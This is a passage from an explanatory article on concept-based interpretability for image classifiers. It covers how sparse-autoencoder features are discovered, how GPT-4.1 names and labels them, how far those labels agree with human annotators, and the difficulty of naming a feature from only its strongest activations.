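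The smaller effect of removal suggests that CAVs from generated images are less sensitive to the concept as it appears in photographs. But the removal test has problems. The editor had to remove "plastic" and "sphere" from pictures of golf balls, and it is unclear what a golf ball that isn't round should look like. Some concepts also have no obvious connection to the class they were paired with, such as "asparagus" and stone walls, so removing them should change little whichever examples were used.

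### Discovering concepts inside the network

The methods described so far start from a word. Others look for recurring patterns in the network's activations and name them afterwards. The main argument for this approach is that a network trained on millions of photographs may draw distinctions for which people have no word. De Santis and colleagues cite AlphaZero, a chess program from which other researchers extracted concepts that they then taught to grandmasters. A list of concepts drawn up in advance would not have included these. Such a list may also include concepts that the data cannot show. For example, language models proposed "warm to the touch" as a concept for photographs of skin lesions.

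De Santis and colleagues built a complete pipeline of this kind. It starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a larger learned set. If a is the list of activations for an image, the autoencoder calculates the features h and then tries to rebuild a from them:

h = ReLU(W(a − b) + c),
â = Vh + b.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts the weights W and V and the constants b and c. The training loss for each image is

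|a − â|² + λ Σ hⱼ.

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each image with as few of them as possible. For a network trained on the bird photographs, an average of 7.7 of the 512 features were active per image.

Before the features are named, they can be checked against the network. De Santis and colleagues removed the features that were hardly ever active and fed the reconstructed activations back into the bird network, which kept about 98% of its accuracy. A network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, kept about 97%. This is good evidence that the features together preserve what the network uses, but it does not show that each feature corresponds to something a person would recognise as a single concept.

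GPT-4.1, a model that accepts both text and images, names the features in words. For each feature, it receives the ten images that activate the feature most, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. Five of the non-activating images are random, and five look similar to the activating ones. A program then merges features whose names have nearly the same meaning, according to a language model.

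For each concept name, GPT-4.1 next labels whether the concept appears in each of up to about 1,000 images. It receives the images in grids of 25, each accompanied by a second grid of the 25 images that activate the feature most. Finally, a new layer learns to predict these labels from the original network's activations, and a classifier predicts the class from the new layer's scores.

The concept score in the finished model therefore predicts how GPT-4.1 would answer a question about the feature's name, rather than measuring the feature that the autoencoder discovered. De Santis and colleagues chose this design because, as they put it, a name is only a hypothesis about what a feature does, and such hypotheses are hard to confirm. The design makes the score fit the name better, but it loosens the score's connection to the network's own distinctions, which were the reason for starting with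 its activations.

The finished models are accurate. When about five concepts had to account for 95% of the evidence for each class, the bird model identified 73.7% of the birds, compared with 76.7% for the original network and 69.1% for a version of VLG-CBM that searched for every concept in every image. But with ten or more concepts, random names did about as well as real ones, so accuracy is a poor measure of the names unless the model uses very few concepts.

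### Do the names fit?

De Santis and colleagues did measure how well GPT-4.1 applies human concept words. They used 293 attributes from CUB, the bird dataset, with 25 photographs for each, and compared GPT-4.1's answers with those of the original online workers:

| What GPT-4.1 received | Agreement with the workers |
|---|---|
| The concept word and a grid of 25 photographs | 65.9% |
| The same, plus 25 example images | 69.5% |
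| The word and the example images, with one photograph at a time | 74.0% |

The workers' labels contain many errors and disputed colours, as De Santis and colleagues acknowledge, so even a perfect observer would not reach 100%. The differences between the rows are more informative, because the word and the photographs stay the same while GPT-4.1's answers change with the examples and with the other pictures on the page. Replacing people with a single model evidently does not produce one fixed rule for each word. Asking about one photograph at a time would be better, but for ImageNet it would have raised the cost from $370 to $9,250.

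A further experiment tested whether the example images or the word influenced GPT-4.1 more. The researchers replaced five of the 25 examples of a concept with images of a different one. GPT-4.1 then wrongly identified the first concept in 23.2% of photographs showing the second and 19.8% of photographs showing neither, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers interpret this as robustness, since GPT-4.1 relied on the word despite a few misleading images. But if a feature's name is slightly wrong, the same reliance would make the labels match the name instead of the feature. Four-fifths of the examples still matched the word, so the experiment does not show what happens when all of them conflict with it.

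These figures concern words and photographs. De Santis and colleagues offer example images, but no score, for how well a name matches the feature it describes. They report that the new layer predicted GPT-4.1's labels well, with an average AUC of 90% for birds, but note that this shows only that the labels are consistent enough to learn.

The names also depend on which model supplies them. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with an open-source model, InternVL3.5, the number of distinct concepts fell from 278 to 195 for birds and from 2,648 to 1,768 for ImageNet, even though the networks and their features were the same. They observed that InternVL3.5 gave more generic names, which the program then merged. They had also changed the language model that compares names, which may explain some of the extra merging. On ImageNet, accuracy with about five concepts fell from 72.2% to 56.8%.

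The names are often as vague as the words on human lists. One name for an ImageNet feature refers to "distinctive clothing". The explanation for a photograph of a great grey shrike included both "gray body with white underparts" and "light gray body, black wings". These names come from different features, but a reader cannot tell from them whether the network distinguishes two shades of grey, two wing colours or something else.

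### What the strongest examples leave out

A name based on a feature's strongest activations may not describe its weaker ones. Suppose a feature activates at 10 for zebras, 4 for tabbies, 2 for wicker chairs and 1 for window blinds. The ten images that activate it most all show zebras, so the naming model labels it "black-and-white stripes". If the feature activates at 2 for a photograph of a café, a reader will look for something faintly zebra-like and not think of the chairs. The naming model was not given the borderline cases, which would show what the feature distinguishes.

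On ImageNet, about 39 features were active per image, the training set has about 1.3 million images, and 2,648 concepts remained at the end. An average concept was therefore active on roughly 19,000 images, and GPT-4.1 chose its name from ten of them. The labelling step also leaves out most of these images, because for such a large set it takes its active images from the strongest 5%. In the much smaller bird collection, an average concept was active on only about 300 photographs, few enough for the pipeline to label all of them, including those with weak activations.

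*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of features that need names. The method starts with a large set of autoencoder features and compares a small concept-based model with an ordinary classifier. In each round, it adds the feature that best explains the remaining differences between the two, stopping when more features no longer help. The selected features are named only at the end, when there may be just a few dozen.

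Naming a feature by a single comparison with CLIP takes little computation, but Stammer and colleagues warn that it can miss the feature's boundaries and counterexamples. They recommend automated tests that generate or edit images, for example to check whether a feature responds to an object's colour or its shape. They still want a person to check the names, which is practical for a few dozen features but not for thousands. A person may also notice when an accurately named feature is a poor reason for the prediction, such as a background that happens to accompany the class.

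Researchers could test the boundary directly by sampling images from the whole range of a feature's activation, including zero, and asking several annotators, who cannot see the activations, whether the feature's name applies to each image. If the share of "yes" answers rises steadily with the activation, the name fits, and the feature may also track the word's borderline cases. If annotators accept the name only for the images that activate the feature most strongly, the name describes those images and not the feature. The test still depends on human annotators, who will disagree about borderline images.
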